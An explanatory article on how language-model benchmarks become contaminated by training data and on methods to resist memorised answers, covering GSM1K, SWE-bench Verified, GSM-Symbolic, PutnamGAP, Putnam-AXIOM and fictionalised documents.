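# Designing language-model benchmarks that resist memorised answers

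## Test contamination and the methods used against it

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with known answers, which researchers use to compare language models. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced a typical one, GSM8K, which contains 8,500 grade-school arithmetic word problems. In one problem, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, and the solver has to find the total, 72. The standard solutions take two to eight calculations. Contractors wrote the problems and other contractors solved them. According to *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a broad comparison of models across many tests, a problem went into the set if the two answers matched. About 1,000 of the problems form the test set.

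A benchmark score is useful as a sign that a model can solve other problems like those in the test. Its validity is the degree to which it measures the ability it is said to measure. Contamination is the presence of test questions, answers or close copies of them in a model's training data. It reduces validity because the model may then give a memorised answer, which is one it gives because it was trained on that question. The two broad responses are to try to keep the questions out of training data and to change them so that a memorised answer no longer helps.

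### How test items reach training data

Developers train language models on text scraped from the web, where most benchmarks are posted with their answers. Removing the original file from the training data is not enough, because people quickly copy new benchmarks into code repositories, discussion forums and derived datasets, as Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant*. Evaluation can also leak a test, since anyone who scores a commercial model over its API (the interface through which outside programs query it) sends the questions to the company that trains it.

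The effect of a leak depends on what leaks as well as how. *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* (Cheng, Chang and Wu, 2025) classifies leaks by training phase, by whether they affect single items or whole datasets, and by whether the question text leaks alone or with its answers. *CoreEval* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested the last distinction on eight open models of 6 to 14 billion parameters and five text-classification tasks. Adding the test questions and their answers to ordinary training data raised average scores by roughly 5 to 11 points. Adding the question text alone left scores about the same, and sometimes lowered them. These were small models choosing among a few labels, so the result may not carry over to problems with long worked solutions.

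Synthetic training data can also contaminate a benchmark, though less obviously. Developers now ask one model to write practice questions for another. *TinyGSM* (2023) prints its prompt, which supplies one grade-school maths problem and requests ten similar ones, each with a solution written as a Python program. A system built on a model with just 1.3 billion parameters, trained on such material, reached 81.5% on GSM8K. This method doesn't require copying test questions, but some problems in a large enough generated set will closely resemble them.

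Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the published training data of Olmo 3 for near-copies, meaning items with the same content as a test item in different words. They searched all of the post-training data and a 1% sample of the pretraining data. They found at least one near-copy of every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and of 76% of the problems in a test drawn from the programming-contest site CodeForces. Some of this overlap is unavoidable. For example, one MBPP exercise is to write a function that flattens a nested list, and any large body of Python code will contain several such functions.

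Developers usually filter out test items by looking for shared runs of words or characters. When Spiesberger and colleagues ran published filters on the pairs they had found, the best single filter caught 6.5%. All the filters together caught 10.9% of the CodeForces pairs and 0.6% of the MBPP pairs. The researchers also found verbatim copies of about half of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, in data that the Olmo team had already filtered. The team has since fixed that error.

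### Remembering, knowing and practising

Contamination is only one reason a model might do better on a test than its ability warrants. For example, a question meant to test whether a model can connect two documents asks who coaches Lionel Messi's team. It comes with two Wikipedia passages, one saying that Messi plays for Inter Miami and the other naming the club's coach, at the time Gerardo Martino.

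A model trained on this question and its answer can reply "Gerardo Martino" from memory. A model that was never trained on the question may still have learned both facts from sports news. This parametric knowledge, which is stored in the model's weights rather than given in the prompt, lets it answer without using the passages. A model with no knowledge of Messi may still have been trained on thousands of two-passage questions, so that it follows a learned routine of finding the team in one passage and looking for the coach in the other.

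Practice on similar questions is the hardest form of contamination to judge, because practice is also how anyone learns. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring AI Reasoning* that a model that has seen three GSM8K-style questions may still need to reason about the fourth, while a model that has seen 10,000 may need only pattern completion for the next. This is an intuition, but Spiesberger and colleagues provide some measurements. They trained Olmo 3 on reworded copies of half the items in MuSR, a set of reasoning problems built around long stories. Accuracy rose from 66% to between 86% and 88%, and it rose just as much on the half the model had not trained on, which memorised answers cannot explain. Training on texts that only resembled MuSR items barely changed the score.

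It is unclear whether the model learned anything more general, because its score on a related set of detective puzzles stayed flat but was close to guessing to begin with. On MBPP, by contrast, exact copies raised accuracy by 17 points on the copied half of the items and 2 points on the other half, which suggests the model memorised answers. Reworded copies seem to have produced ordinary learning, since they raised accuracy by 7 to 9 points on both halves and also raised the score on a separate coding test, HumanEval, from 55% to 67%.

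The team then tried a dose closer to what it had found in real training data: four reworded copies of each of 125 MuSR items among 10,000 training examples. Across three models, scores on unseen MuSR items ended 10 to 11 points above those of models trained without the copies. (For Olmo, part of that gap came from the uncontaminated model getting worse.)

One objection, which Spiesberger and colleagues concede has force, is that none of this matters if developers can train models on every common task, since users will then get what they need. Even so, a well-practised model's GSM8K result is decent evidence of how it will perform on similar problems but poor evidence of how it will perform on unfamiliar ones.

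Methods for editing a test vary widely in how well they remove these advantages. A surface rename changes names or symbols but leaves the reasoning and the answer otherwise the same. Test authors can also change the numbers so that the answer changes, replace real people, places and facts with invented ones, or add distractors, which are text that does not affect the correct answer. The table shows what each change could remove in principle if done well.

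| Change to the question | Memorised answer | Parametric knowledge | Practice with the question type |
|---|---|---|---|
| New names only | Only if recall depends on the exact wording | Only if the old names were real and carried useful facts | No |
| New numbers | Yes, if the correct answer changes | No | No |
| Invented content | Yes, if the correct answer changes | Yes, for facts about whatever the author replaced | No |
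| Distractors | Only if recall depends on the exact wording | No | Partly, if the practice questions had no irrelevant text |

Few of these methods prevent a model from doing well because it was trained on problems of the same form. If a maths problem asks for 48 plus half of 48, changing the number to 62 and the character's name from Natalia to Priya still leaves "a number plus half of it", and a model drilled on that form will solve it. Puzzles newly generated by a program have the same weakness, since a developer can train on the program's output.

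### GSM1K: writing the test again

*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) introduced GSM1K, a new version of GSM8K that researchers at the data company Scale AI created from scratch. They showed human annotators three GSM8K problems at a time and asked them to write a new one that took a set number of steps to solve. No language models were used. Other annotators then solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and 1,375 of 2,108 drafts passed this check and a further audit. Because models make more mistakes with larger numbers, the team discarded more problems until the sizes of the answers matched those in GSM8K, which left 1,205.

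The comparison depends on how closely the two sets match in difficulty, so the team checked this in several ways. People asked to pick the one GSM1K problem out of five succeeded 21.8% of the time, against 20% for guessing. Fourteen annotators working for 15 minutes solved an average of 4.4 GSM1K problems and 4.1 GSM8K problems, so GSM1K was, if anything, slightly easier. Two old models trained on data from before GSM8K also did about equally well on both sets, but this is weak evidence because models of that generation solved few such problems.

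Some models scored up to 8% lower on GSM1K than on GSM8K. (Al-Lawati and colleagues cite 13% for the same study, but the paper itself gives 8%.) This difference is a familiarity gap, meaning a model's score on familiar items minus its score on matched unfamiliar ones. The Phi and Mistral families showed a gap at nearly every model size, while the leading models at the time, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, showed little or none. Even a model with a clear gap could be competent. Phi-2 scored 6% lower on GSM1K but still solved more than half of the new problems.

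Zhang and colleagues also asked whether memorised test items caused the gap. If they did, models that assign a high probability to GSM8K's exact wording should show larger gaps. These models tended to, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. One of the models with the largest gaps, a Mistral variant trained with feedback on individual solution steps, assigned the wording a fairly low probability. The Llemma models had seen a few GSM8K problems in training but showed almost no gap. The team suspects other causes besides leaked questions, such as developers collecting training data that resembles GSM8K, or choosing which version of a model to release by its GSM8K score. A familiarity gap can therefore show that a score is inflated without identifying the cause.

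### The withdrawal of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix real software. OpenAI released it in August 2024 as a set of 500 problems that engineers had selected from an earlier benchmark, SWE-bench. Each problem comes from a resolved issue in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the issue text and the code from before the fix, and its change must pass hidden tests.

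In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and urged other developers to do the same. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons, the first of which is faulty problems rather than contamination. Engineers audited 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not consistently solve and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Many of the hidden tests required a particular function name or a feature that the issue text never mentioned. The team had picked problems that models often failed, so 59.4% is not the rate for the whole benchmark, but at least 82 of the 500 problems were faulty.

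The other reason is that models had seen the answers. OpenAI used GPT-5 to probe three other models, GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview, for up to 15 turns per problem, and another model checked that GPT-5's prompts had not revealed the details. For some problems, all three reproduced the original human fix or specific wording from the problem statement. Given only a problem's ID number, Gemini reproduced the fix, including the line numbers. OpenAI published examples but no overall rate, so it is unknown how much contamination had raised the scores.

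Contamination and hidden tests that demand something the issue text leaves out make each other worse, because a model that has seen the fix passes where one that reasons well from the text fails. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue text does not ask for. In its written reasoning, the model dated the parameter to around release 4.1 of the web framework Django. Strictly speaking, the model was using knowledge of Django's history learned in training, not a memorised answer, and an experienced Django developer might have known it too.

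OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, where its probes had found fewer and milder signs of contamination, but it withdrew the recommendation within months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the newer test's tasks are broken, so the test was not valid despite its cleaner data. In one case, The Decoder reported, the instructions called for a single space and the hidden test expected two. OpenAI named no replacement and called for new benchmarks that experienced developers write for the purpose.

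### Keeping questions out of training

The most direct protection is to keep the questions secret. Zhang and colleagues kept GSM1K private and promised to publish it by June 2025, or sooner if three unrelated open models reached 95%. They still had to send the questions to companies over APIs, so they held back a few extra problems in case of a leak. Outsiders also cannot check secret questions for errors, and SWE-bench Verified shows how many errors such checks can find. Al-Lawati and colleagues describe schemes in which a trusted third party runs the tests. These schemes limit how often developers can test and add costs that are hardest for open-source projects to bear. Good private questions are also expensive to write, as OpenAI acknowledges of its own privately written tests.

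A benchmark can instead ask about events that took place after the model's training data ends. *AntiLeakBench* (Wu, Pan and colleagues, 2025), the source of the Messi question, argues that newly published questions are not enough, because an exam or coding site may republish old material. Its program searches Wikidata, a public database of facts, for entries that changed after a given date, such as Messi's team, which changed from Paris Saint-Germain to Inter Miami in July 2023. The program then finds a Wikipedia article revised after the change, checks that the article's summary names both the player and the new club, and writes the question from a template. Human checkers found more than 96% of the sampled answers and passages correct.

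Most of the models that Wu and colleagues tested did worse on facts from after their cutoff dates. In a multiple-choice version, one Mistral model's accuracy fell from 91.0% to 85.5%, while the rate at which it chose the outdated answer rose from 6.4% to 13.3%. Wu and colleagues call the higher earlier scores contamination. Under the definition used here, those scores mostly reflect parametric knowledge, because the program wrote all the questions afresh and only the facts were old. The outdated answers also suggest that the later questions have an added difficulty, since the correct answer conflicts with what the model learned in training.

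Zhao and colleagues apply the same idea to existing tests with a system called CoreEval. It identifies the people and organisations in a test item, looks up recent events involving them in a news database, and has a language model rewrite the item around those events while keeping its original label. When the team trained eight models on the test set and its answers, average scores rose by 4.7 to 10.7 points on the original items and by 0.4 to 1.6 points on the updated ones. Rewording the items without adding news limited the rise to between 1.5 and 2.4 points, so most of the reduction came from rewording. CoreEval has so far handled only classification tasks.

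Questions written after a model's training cutoff guard against memorised answers only until models with later cutoffs are released. Benchmark maintainers must therefore keep replacing the questions, which makes scores from different years hard to compare.

Marker strings, usually called canary strings, are easy to add. The benchmark's author puts a unique sequence of characters in every file, and before training, developers delete any document that contains it. OpenAI recommends adhering strictly to canary strings and password-protecting posted test files. Marker strings work only if every developer cooperates, and they fail when someone pastes a question into a forum without the marker or rewords it. Encrypting the files stops a scraper from reading them, but anyone who runs the test has to decrypt them, and scrapers can read the questions if someone accidentally uploads a decrypted copy.

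In a position paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, Al-Lawati and colleagues propose releasing test data in a form that a model can answer from but cannot learn from. The proposal relies on a difference between training and use in the Transformer, the design behind most language models. Training adjusts the model to predict each token (a word or piece of a word) from the ones before it, minimising −Σ log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), which requires the tokens themselves. To continue a text it has already processed, a model needs only some stored numbers: a cache of "keys" and "values" from every layer, and the last token's internal state just before the final layer. The benchmark's author would run each question through a reference model and publish these numbers with the plain-text answer. Evaluators would then translate the numbers into the internal format of the model they wanted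 to test.

Nobody has yet shown that this scheme works for a whole benchmark. The paper's evidence on translation comes from work on joining parts of different networks and on transferring small add-on modules between models. Storage is inconvenient but probably manageable. For one 7-billion-parameter model, 100,000 tokens take 50 gigabytes, which compression could reduce to about 350 megabytes. The scheme is poorly suited to tests in which the situation changes in response to the model's actions, and it does not apply to models that are not Transformers.

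The more serious difficulty is that such a cache may not keep the questions secret. Al-Lawati and colleagues acknowledge attacks that recover the original text from it, though these work less well on newer designs. A simpler attack may also work, since a model that can answer a question from the cache could presumably be told to repeat the question as ordinary text, which could then be used for training.

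### When the content should stay as it is

Changing a question's content is the wrong choice when the test measures knowledge of that content. MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam across academic subjects, includes a question on the name of the fallacy of arguing that a lack of evidence proves something. The answer is "appeal to ignorance". As Nwadike and colleagues observe, someone who has never met the term cannot work it out from the question. If an invented name replaced the term, nobody could know the answer, and if the question also defined that name, it would test reading instead.

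A test of factual knowledge measures what a model learned in training, so only the test items need to stay out of the training data. Questions about facts that postdate the training data are unsuitable because the model cannot have stored those facts. Benchmark designers can instead reword the items, keep them private, or draw new ones from the same body of facts. They can also ask for the same fact in the opposite direction. This catches some rote answers, but a model that never saw the test item may also know a fact in one direction and fail to retrieve it in the other.

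Many practical tests mix knowledge with skill. Fixing a bug in Django takes reasoning about code and some familiarity with Django. Renaming every function in the framework would make it harder for a model to match the task to the published fix, but it would also keep the model from using knowledge that any employer would want a Django programmer to have.

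## Changing names and numbers inside a question

A benchmark author can change a question's details but keep its reasoning by turning the question into a template. The template replaces some names or numbers with variables and includes rules for filling them and computing the answer. A short program can then produce variants of the question. The method suits arithmetic because a formula gives each variant's correct answer, so nobody has to solve the variants by hand.

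### Building a template

The steps below largely follow those that *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) applied to GSM8K. The example is the problem in which Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May.

1. Choose an item whose solution is a fixed series of calculations. Here the solver halves 48 and adds the result to 48.
2. Mark the variables. Natalia becomes a name slot, 48 becomes x, and "half as many" becomes "1/k as many", with k = 2 in the original.
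3. Set ranges and constraints. Let x run from 20 to 98 and let k be 2 or 3. Require k to divide x, since otherwise someone sells a fraction of a clip in May.
4. Write the answer formula, x + x/k.
5. Put the original values back in. With x = 48 and k = 2 the constraints hold and the formula gives 72, as it should. Mirzadeh and colleagues also checked that none of the original values still appeared in the template's text, which would mean that the author had missed one.
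6. Sample values and read the results. The GSM-Symbolic team read ten random samples per template. After testing the models, it reread any question that fewer than two of them had solved.

In one variant from this template, Priya sells to 62 friends in April and half as many in May, for a total of 62 + 31 = 93. In another, Tomás sells to 45 friends and then a third as many, for a total of 45 + 15 = 60.

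With x = 54 and k = 3, the answer is 54 + 18 = 72, the same as in the original question, so a model could get this variant right by repeating the memorised answer. The program should discard variants whose answer matches the original answer.

The width of the ranges also matters. If x had to stay within 10 of the original 48, the template would yield only 16 usable pairs of numbers. The wider range yields 64, but its even numbers average 59, so the typical variant has larger numbers than the original. Ranges tend to grow upwards because small positive numbers leave little room to widen them downwards. This upward shift mattered for GSM-Symbolic.

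### What GSM-Symbolic found

Mirzadeh and colleagues, most of them at Apple, made templates from 100 GSM8K test questions and drew 50 variants from each. This gave them 50 tests of 100 questions, each containing one variant of every original. They ran 25 models on these tests, all of them now old. Of these, 21 were open models with 2 to 27 billion parameters and four were from OpenAI.

In GSM-Symbolic, each model's score varied across sets of question variants. Gemma2-9B's best and worst scores were more than 12 points apart, and Phi-3.5-mini's about 15. Of the 25 models, 21 scored higher on the original questions than they typically did on the variants. Phi-2 fell from 53.0% on the originals to an average of 41.4% on the variants, and Gemma2-9B from 87.0% to 79.1%, but GPT-4o only from 95.0% to 94.9%. GSM-Symbolic offers contamination as one explanation. It also hypothesises that the models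 were replicating reasoning steps from their training data instead of reasoning.

The researchers also changed names and numbers separately. When only the names changed, a model's original score was usually near the middle of its scores on the variants. Scores fell and varied more when only the numbers changed, and changing both had the largest effect.

A model's accuracy may fall more when a question's numbers are changed than when its names are. Memorisation could explain this, because a memorised answer stays correct when a name changes but usually not when a number does. The new numbers could also simply be harder to calculate with.

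Two further versions, P1 and P2, make each question longer. P1 adds one clause and P2 adds two. In one problem, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first 10 minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so a 60-minute call costs $31. P1 lowers the price to $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes, which reduces the bill to $24. P2 keeps that change and adds a 25% discount on bills above $10, which reduces the bill to $18.

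On GSM-Symbolic, Gemma2-9B's chat version scored 79.1% on the standard variants, 68.1% on P1, which adds one clause to each question, and 41.8% on P2, which adds two. GPT-4o scored 94.9%, 93.9% and 88.0%, and o1-preview showed no decline. Each added clause in P1 and P2 affects the answer, unlike those in a separate version, GSM-NoOp. Because P1 and P2 problems are longer and harder, a lower score on them is not evidence of memorisation.

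### How much of the decline was chance

*Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov, 2025) reanalyses the published scores. Its starting point is that a 100-question test is a small sample. If a model has probability p of answering each question correctly, its number of correct answers has a standard deviation of √(100 × p × (1 − p)).

For Phi-3.5-mini, which averaged 82.1%, the formula gives a standard deviation of 3.8 points, and the actual figure was 3.4. Among 50 such tests, chance alone would put the best and worst scores about 17 points apart, so a range of 15 needs no special explanation. The formula also accounts for the wider spread that Mirzadeh and colleagues saw on harder questions. Because p × (1 − p) is largest when p is one half, a strong model's scores spread out as its accuracy falls towards 50%.

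The original score is uncertain too, since it comes from a single set of 100 questions. Phi-3.5-mini's 88% is compatible with a true accuracy from about 80% to 93%, a range that includes its average on the variants. When Ivanova and colleagues tested each model separately, only four of the 25 showed a statistically significant difference, with three doing worse on the variants and one doing better. Testing models together gave weak evidence of a general decline, with a p-value of 0.047 for seven large models from different families and 0.078 for seven small ones.

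They also found that the new questions used larger numbers than the originals. The GSM-Symbolic paper's example template is based on a question in which a child has 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals and 9 stacking rings, and a new tube of bouncy balls brings the total to 62, so the tube held 14 balls. The template only allows totals from 100 to 500 and from 85 to 200 bouncy balls, so it can never produce the original question.

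Ivanova and colleagues measured how often two models got plain additions wrong and used those error rates to estimate the effect of larger numbers on this template. They estimated that Phi-3.5-mini would get all three calculations right 82.1% of the time with the larger numbers and 86.6% of the time with numbers closer to the original. That 4.5-point difference is not far from the model's overall decline of 5.9 points. For Llama-3-8B's chat version, the difference was only 0.8 points. Larger numbers could therefore explain much of the decline for some models, but an estimate from one template doesn't establish that they did.

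Mirzadeh and colleagues had anticipated the objection that models might score lower on GSM-Symbolic because of arithmetic errors. They extracted the equations from solutions written by the chat version of Gemma2-9B and found that 98.9% were correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on GSM-Symbolic. Over a four-step problem, that difference would lower accuracy by two or three percentage points.

A later version of GSM-Symbolic accepts that most of the declines in accuracy are not significant under Ivanova and colleagues' assumptions, but rejects those assumptions. It argues that a person should solve either every renamed copy of a grade-school question or none, depending on whether they understand it, so answers should not be modelled as weighted coin tosses. Gemma2-9B failed some renamed copies of questions that it had solved, even though the arithmetic was identical.

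This is a fair complaint about consistency, but it barely supports the contamination explanation, because a model can also get a question wrong after its names are changed even if it never saw the original.

Published averages do not show which questions each model got wrong, so Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the open models on the same questions. Their statistical model gives each template its own difficulty, so it compares each variant with its original.

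Nineteen of the 20 models scored lower on the variants, and the average drop across all 20 was 5.3 points. The difference was significant for eight models when each was tested alone. After a correction for running 20 tests, only Phi-2's fall from 60.0% to 39.7% remained significant. Długosz and colleagues confirmed that the variants contained larger numbers than the originals. When they accounted for this, four of the eight differences were no longer significant.

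The rerun also points to a probable mistake in the original results. The GSM-Symbolic paper lists identical variant scores for the base and chat versions of five models, including Llama-3-8B and Gemma-7B. In the paper, base Llama-3-8B appears to improve from 61.0% on the original questions to 74.6% on the variants, but in the rerun it fell from 55.0% to 47.4%. Gemma-7B appears to drop from 50.0% to 25.6%, but in the rerun it went from 48.0% to 47.7%. These are two of the four models for which Ivanova and colleagues found a significant difference.

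To look for causes, Długosz and colleagues changed the answer format for the eight affected models. When Phi-2 wrote a short Python function and left the arithmetic to the computer, it solved 63.0% of the originals and 66.6% of the variants. This suggests that arithmetic was the difficulty, although writing code could also keep a model from reciting a worded solution it had memorised. Larger numbers did not explain the gap for Gemma-2-9B and Mathstral, a model trained for mathematics, and the researchers found no explanation except patterns learned in training.

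The evidence still shows a modest decline among small models from 2024 when the numbers change, but no clear decline for the strongest models of the time. Memorisation probably contributed in some cases. Phi-2, for example, also did worse on GSM1K, which matched the size of its answers to those in GSM8K, so larger answers cannot explain that result. But the average decline on GSM-Symbolic does not measure contamination, because GSM-Symbolic changed the difficulty of the arithmetic along with the answers.

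### Renaming variables in competition problems

Advanced mathematics allows a cleaner test of renaming, because variables can be renamed without changing the numbers. *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning* (Hao, Zhai and Wan, 2025) introduces such a test, PutnamGAP, built from 1,051 problems set between 1938 and 2024 in the Putnam, a competition for undergraduates in North America. For each problem, it includes four versions with surface renaming and one deeper rewrite.

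One problem from 1938 concerns the shape of a buoy with volume V = (5/3)πr²h. The descriptive rename replaces V, r and h with "volume", "radius" and "altitude". The unrelated rename uses ordinary words that have nothing to do with the problem, such as "calendar" for the volume. The misleading rename uses mathematical terms that suggest the wrong quantity, such as "surfacearea" for the volume. The garbled rename uses strings of random letters.

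OpenAI's o3 model receives each symbol, labelled as a free variable or a fixed quantity, and proposes a new name. Constants such as π keep their names. A program then rejects any name the problem already uses, because reusing one could change the mathematics. If r were renamed h, for example, two independent quantities would merge and the buoy's volume would become (5/3)πh³.

Renaming variables can also change ordinary words by mistake. When Hao and colleagues applied their renames to solutions that models had written, the variable "a" became "coefalpha", but so did the English article "a", which produced the phrase "coefalpha randomly chosen point".

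The team ran 18 models on all the versions. The table gives the average drop in accuracy and the scores of two of the stronger models.

| Version | New name for the volume V | Average drop, 18 models (points) | Gemini 2.5 Pro (%) | o3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | V | – | 78.4 | 51.5 |
| Descriptive rename | volume | 0.8 | 75.2 | 52.8 |
| Unrelated rename | calendar | 2.7 | 74.3 | 47.6 |
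| Misleading rename | surfacearea | 2.9 | 72.8 | 49.5 |
| Garbled rename | mnbvcxza | 3.2 | 72.9 | 46.8 |
| Rewrite with a new setting | – | 10.0 | 63.5 | 38.6 |

All four renames change the original wording, so all four should lower scores if models rely on exact wording. The descriptive rename hardly lowered them. The other three lowered them by about three points, probably in part because they make a problem harder to follow. For example, the buoy problem fixes the surface area and asks about the volume, so calling the volume "surfacearea" would confuse a person too. These drops therefore combine any effect of memorisation with the effect of harder reading.

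### Keeping the plan and changing the problem

The rewrites in PutnamGAP go further than putting new numbers into a template. They change the mathematical setting, and with it the answer, but are meant to preserve the plan of the proof. To make each rewrite, a model breaks the official solution into steps and describes each in general terms. It then replaces an object at the start of the proof, carries the replacement through every later step, and writes the question that the new proof answers.

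The paper uses the inequality a + b ≥ 2√(ab) for positive numbers as an example. It follows from (√a − √b)² ≥ 0 by expanding the square and moving the middle term to the other side. Replacing b with b + c gives a + b + c ≥ 2√(ab + ac), a different statement that can be proved with the same steps.

A small trial outside the Putnam includes a question with a numerical answer. The original congruence is 617n ≡ 943n (mod 18), which means that the two sides leave the same remainder when divided by 18. Subtracting the left side from the right gives 326n ≡ 0 (mod 18), which reduces to 2n ≡ 0 (mod 18), so the smallest positive solution is 9. The rewritten version, 73n ≡ 293n (mod 24), reduces in the same way to 4n ≡ 0 (mod 24), so the answer is 6.

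Five runs of o3 judged each rewrite, and the program accepted it only after all five approved it in two consecutive rounds. Sixty-four of the 1,051 rewrites needed repairs before they passed. Hao and colleagues calculate that the chance of a faulty rewrite passing is below one in ten billion, but this figure is not credible. The calculation assumes that the judges make independent mistakes, which is unlikely when all five are the same model. It also takes its error rate from an audit of 25 rejected rewrites, which can reveal good rewrites that the judges wrongly rejected but not bad ones that they let through. Better evidence is that people checked a tenth of the accepted rewrites and found no substantive errors.

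The larger problem is that many of the rewrites may be harder than the originals. The team showed another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, each original and its rewrite without saying which was which. It rated 487 of the rewrites as harder, 537 as equally difficult and 27 as easier. On the 537 equal pairs, average accuracy fell by 3.4 points, from 21.5% to 18.1%, compared with the overall drop of 10 points. Renames of those same problems lowered accuracy by between 0.2 and 2.0 points. A good part of the overall drop therefore seems to come from harder problems, although the rewrites still lowered accuracy more than the renames did.

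The effect also appears in DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a newer model. Among 76 sampled problems where it gave usable answers to both versions, it solved 56.6% of the originals and 32.9% of the rewrites. The garbled rename lowered its score by 11.8 points on a similar sample, and the other three renames had smaller effects that could be due to chance.

### Two explanations of failure

Hao and colleagues argue that models fail on renamed and rewritten problems for different reasons. They suggest that after a rename, a model loses track of each symbol's role and departs from a solution it could previously produce, which they call self-inconsistency. After a rewrite, they suggest, the model fails to carry the proof plan into the new setting, which they call strategy drift.

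Part of the evidence comes from comparing the wording of solutions. For renamed problems, the team translated the names back and measured how much each solution's wording overlapped with the model's own correct solution to the original. Failed attempts overlapped less than successful ones, by an average of 0.75 standard deviations. The difference shrank to 0.23 when the team used an expert's solution for the comparison instead. For rewritten problems, the team could compare solutions only with an expert's, and the difference was 0.35.

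These figures fit the proposed explanation but don't establish it. A wrong solution will usually differ from a right one whatever caused the error, and 0.35 is not much larger than 0.23.

The other part is an experiment in which the team took problems that four models had solved in their original form but failed in a changed form, and gave the models a hint, the opening of an expert solution up to about the first equation. On renamed problems, the hint raised the success rate from 23–27% to 35–44%, depending on the type of rename. On rewritten problems, the rate rose from 15.8% to 23.3%, which was not statistically significant. Hao and colleagues conclude that hints fix failures on renamed problems but not on rewritten ones. However, the result for rewrites rests on only 21 cases in which the hint changed the outcome, compared with 118 for renames, so the experiment could easily have missed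 a real but smaller benefit.

In the same experiment, asking again without any hint fixed about a quarter of the failures on renamed problems, which shows that the models' answers vary between attempts. Because the main test ran each model once per problem, this variation accounts for some of another figure in the paper, that models failed on average 34% of the renamed versions of problems they had solved. Their overall scores fell by only one to three points, so they must also have solved many renamed problems whose originals they had failed.

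When names in the problems were replaced with misleading ones, 63% of Claude Opus 4's failures on problems it had previously solved were answers that were very short or much shorter than its original solution. The model apparently abandoned these problems after little reasoning, so the failures are weak evidence about whether it had relied on memory before.

### Why a new answer protects better than a new name

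*Putnam-AXIOM* (Gulati, Miranda and colleagues, 2025), another benchmark built from the Putnam, contains 522 problems, each with a single checkable answer. The team wrote programs that generate variants of 100 of them. For 63 problems, the programs change only the variable names, so the answer stays the same. For the other 37, they also change constants, which changes the answer. The team reworded the questions as well.

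All 19 models in the comparison did worse on the variants. The size of the drop is less clear, because the paper reports o1-preview's decline as 46.8% in its abstract and 17% in its results section. The main scores also combine the two types of change, so readers can't tell from them how much each contributed.

An experiment with deliberate contamination is more informative. Gulati and colleagues fine-tuned a model on the material, which raised its accuracy from 23% to 80% on the 100 original problems and from 12% to 33% on the variants. If the model had recognised every renamed problem and repeated the memorised answer, it should have scored about 50% on the variants from the 63 name-only problems alone, since 80% of 63 is about 50. It scored only 33%, so the new names and new wording together must have blocked some recall. They may not have blocked all of it, because repeated answers could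 account for some of the 21-point rise.

Renaming prevents only recall that depends on exact wording. A model that has learned the problem in a more general form can recognise it under new names, and may even undo the change. In a small trial by Hao and colleagues, a short instruction to translate garbled names back into clear symbols raised o3's accuracy on 100 problems from 48% to 58%, although the gain could have been due to chance. Proofs make up 803 of the 1,051 PutnamGAP problems, and a memorised proof remains valid once its symbols are changed to match the question.

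A steady score after a surface rename is also hard to interpret, because the model may have solved the problem both times or recognised it both times and given the same memorised answer. If the change also alters the correct answer, repeating the memorised one can no longer explain a steady score. A model that replies "72" to the question about Priya's 62 friends is wrong, and its reply suggests that it memorised the original answer. To reply "93", it must at least have used the new number.

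A question with a changed number may still take very little reasoning to answer. One Putnam-AXIOM problem asks how many points in a square grid cannot be the end of a certain kind of spiral path. With coordinates from 0 to 2011 the answer is 10,053, and with coordinates from 0 to 4680 it is 23,398. The official solution adds up five lines of excluded points, and for coordinates from 0 to N the total is (N + 1) + N + N + (N − 1) + (N − 2), or 5N − 2. A model that had memorised only 10,053 would fail the variant, but one that had memorised the solution could replace 2011 with 4680 and get it right without working out which points the spiral cannot reach.

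## Replacing real people and places throughout a document

A maths problem about Natalia's clips is a few lines long, so its template needs only a few variables. Many benchmarks give the model a long document, such as an encyclopedia article or a novel, and ask questions about it. The model may have memorised facts about the subject, so benchmark designers write a fictitious version of the document, replacing real people, places and organisations with invented ones, so that the model has to take the facts from the text.

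In early versions of this method, people chose which words to replace. Annotators for *∞Bench* (2024), a test that uses very long texts, renamed the main characters of published novels to make "fake novels". Annotators for *LV-Eval* (2024) picked keywords in each question and answer, replaced them throughout the text, and revised the substitutes until the text no longer contradicted itself. A renamed novel keeps its plot, though, so a model trained on discussions of the book may still recognise it.

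### Why find-and-replace is not enough

This example document has three sentences: "Toronto became a city in 1834. The University of Toronto, which took that name in 1850, has 3 campuses, 1 downtown and 2 in the suburbs. Geoffrey Hinton, who taught computer science there, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics." The table gives a replacement for each name and number, and the rule the replacement must satisfy.

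| Original | Replacement | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Toronto | Metrovale | Must sound like a city |
| University of Toronto | University of Metrovale | Must contain the city's new name |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Caleb Ardent | Must be a person's name |
| Nobel Prize in Physics | Tessary Prize in Physics | Must be an award for the same subject |
| 1834 | 1871 | Must come before the university's year |
| 1850 | 1883 | Must fall between the city's year and the prize |
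| 2024 | 2011 | Must come after the university's year |
| 3 campuses | 5 campuses | Must equal downtown plus suburban campuses |
| 1 downtown | 2 downtown | Must be at least 1 |
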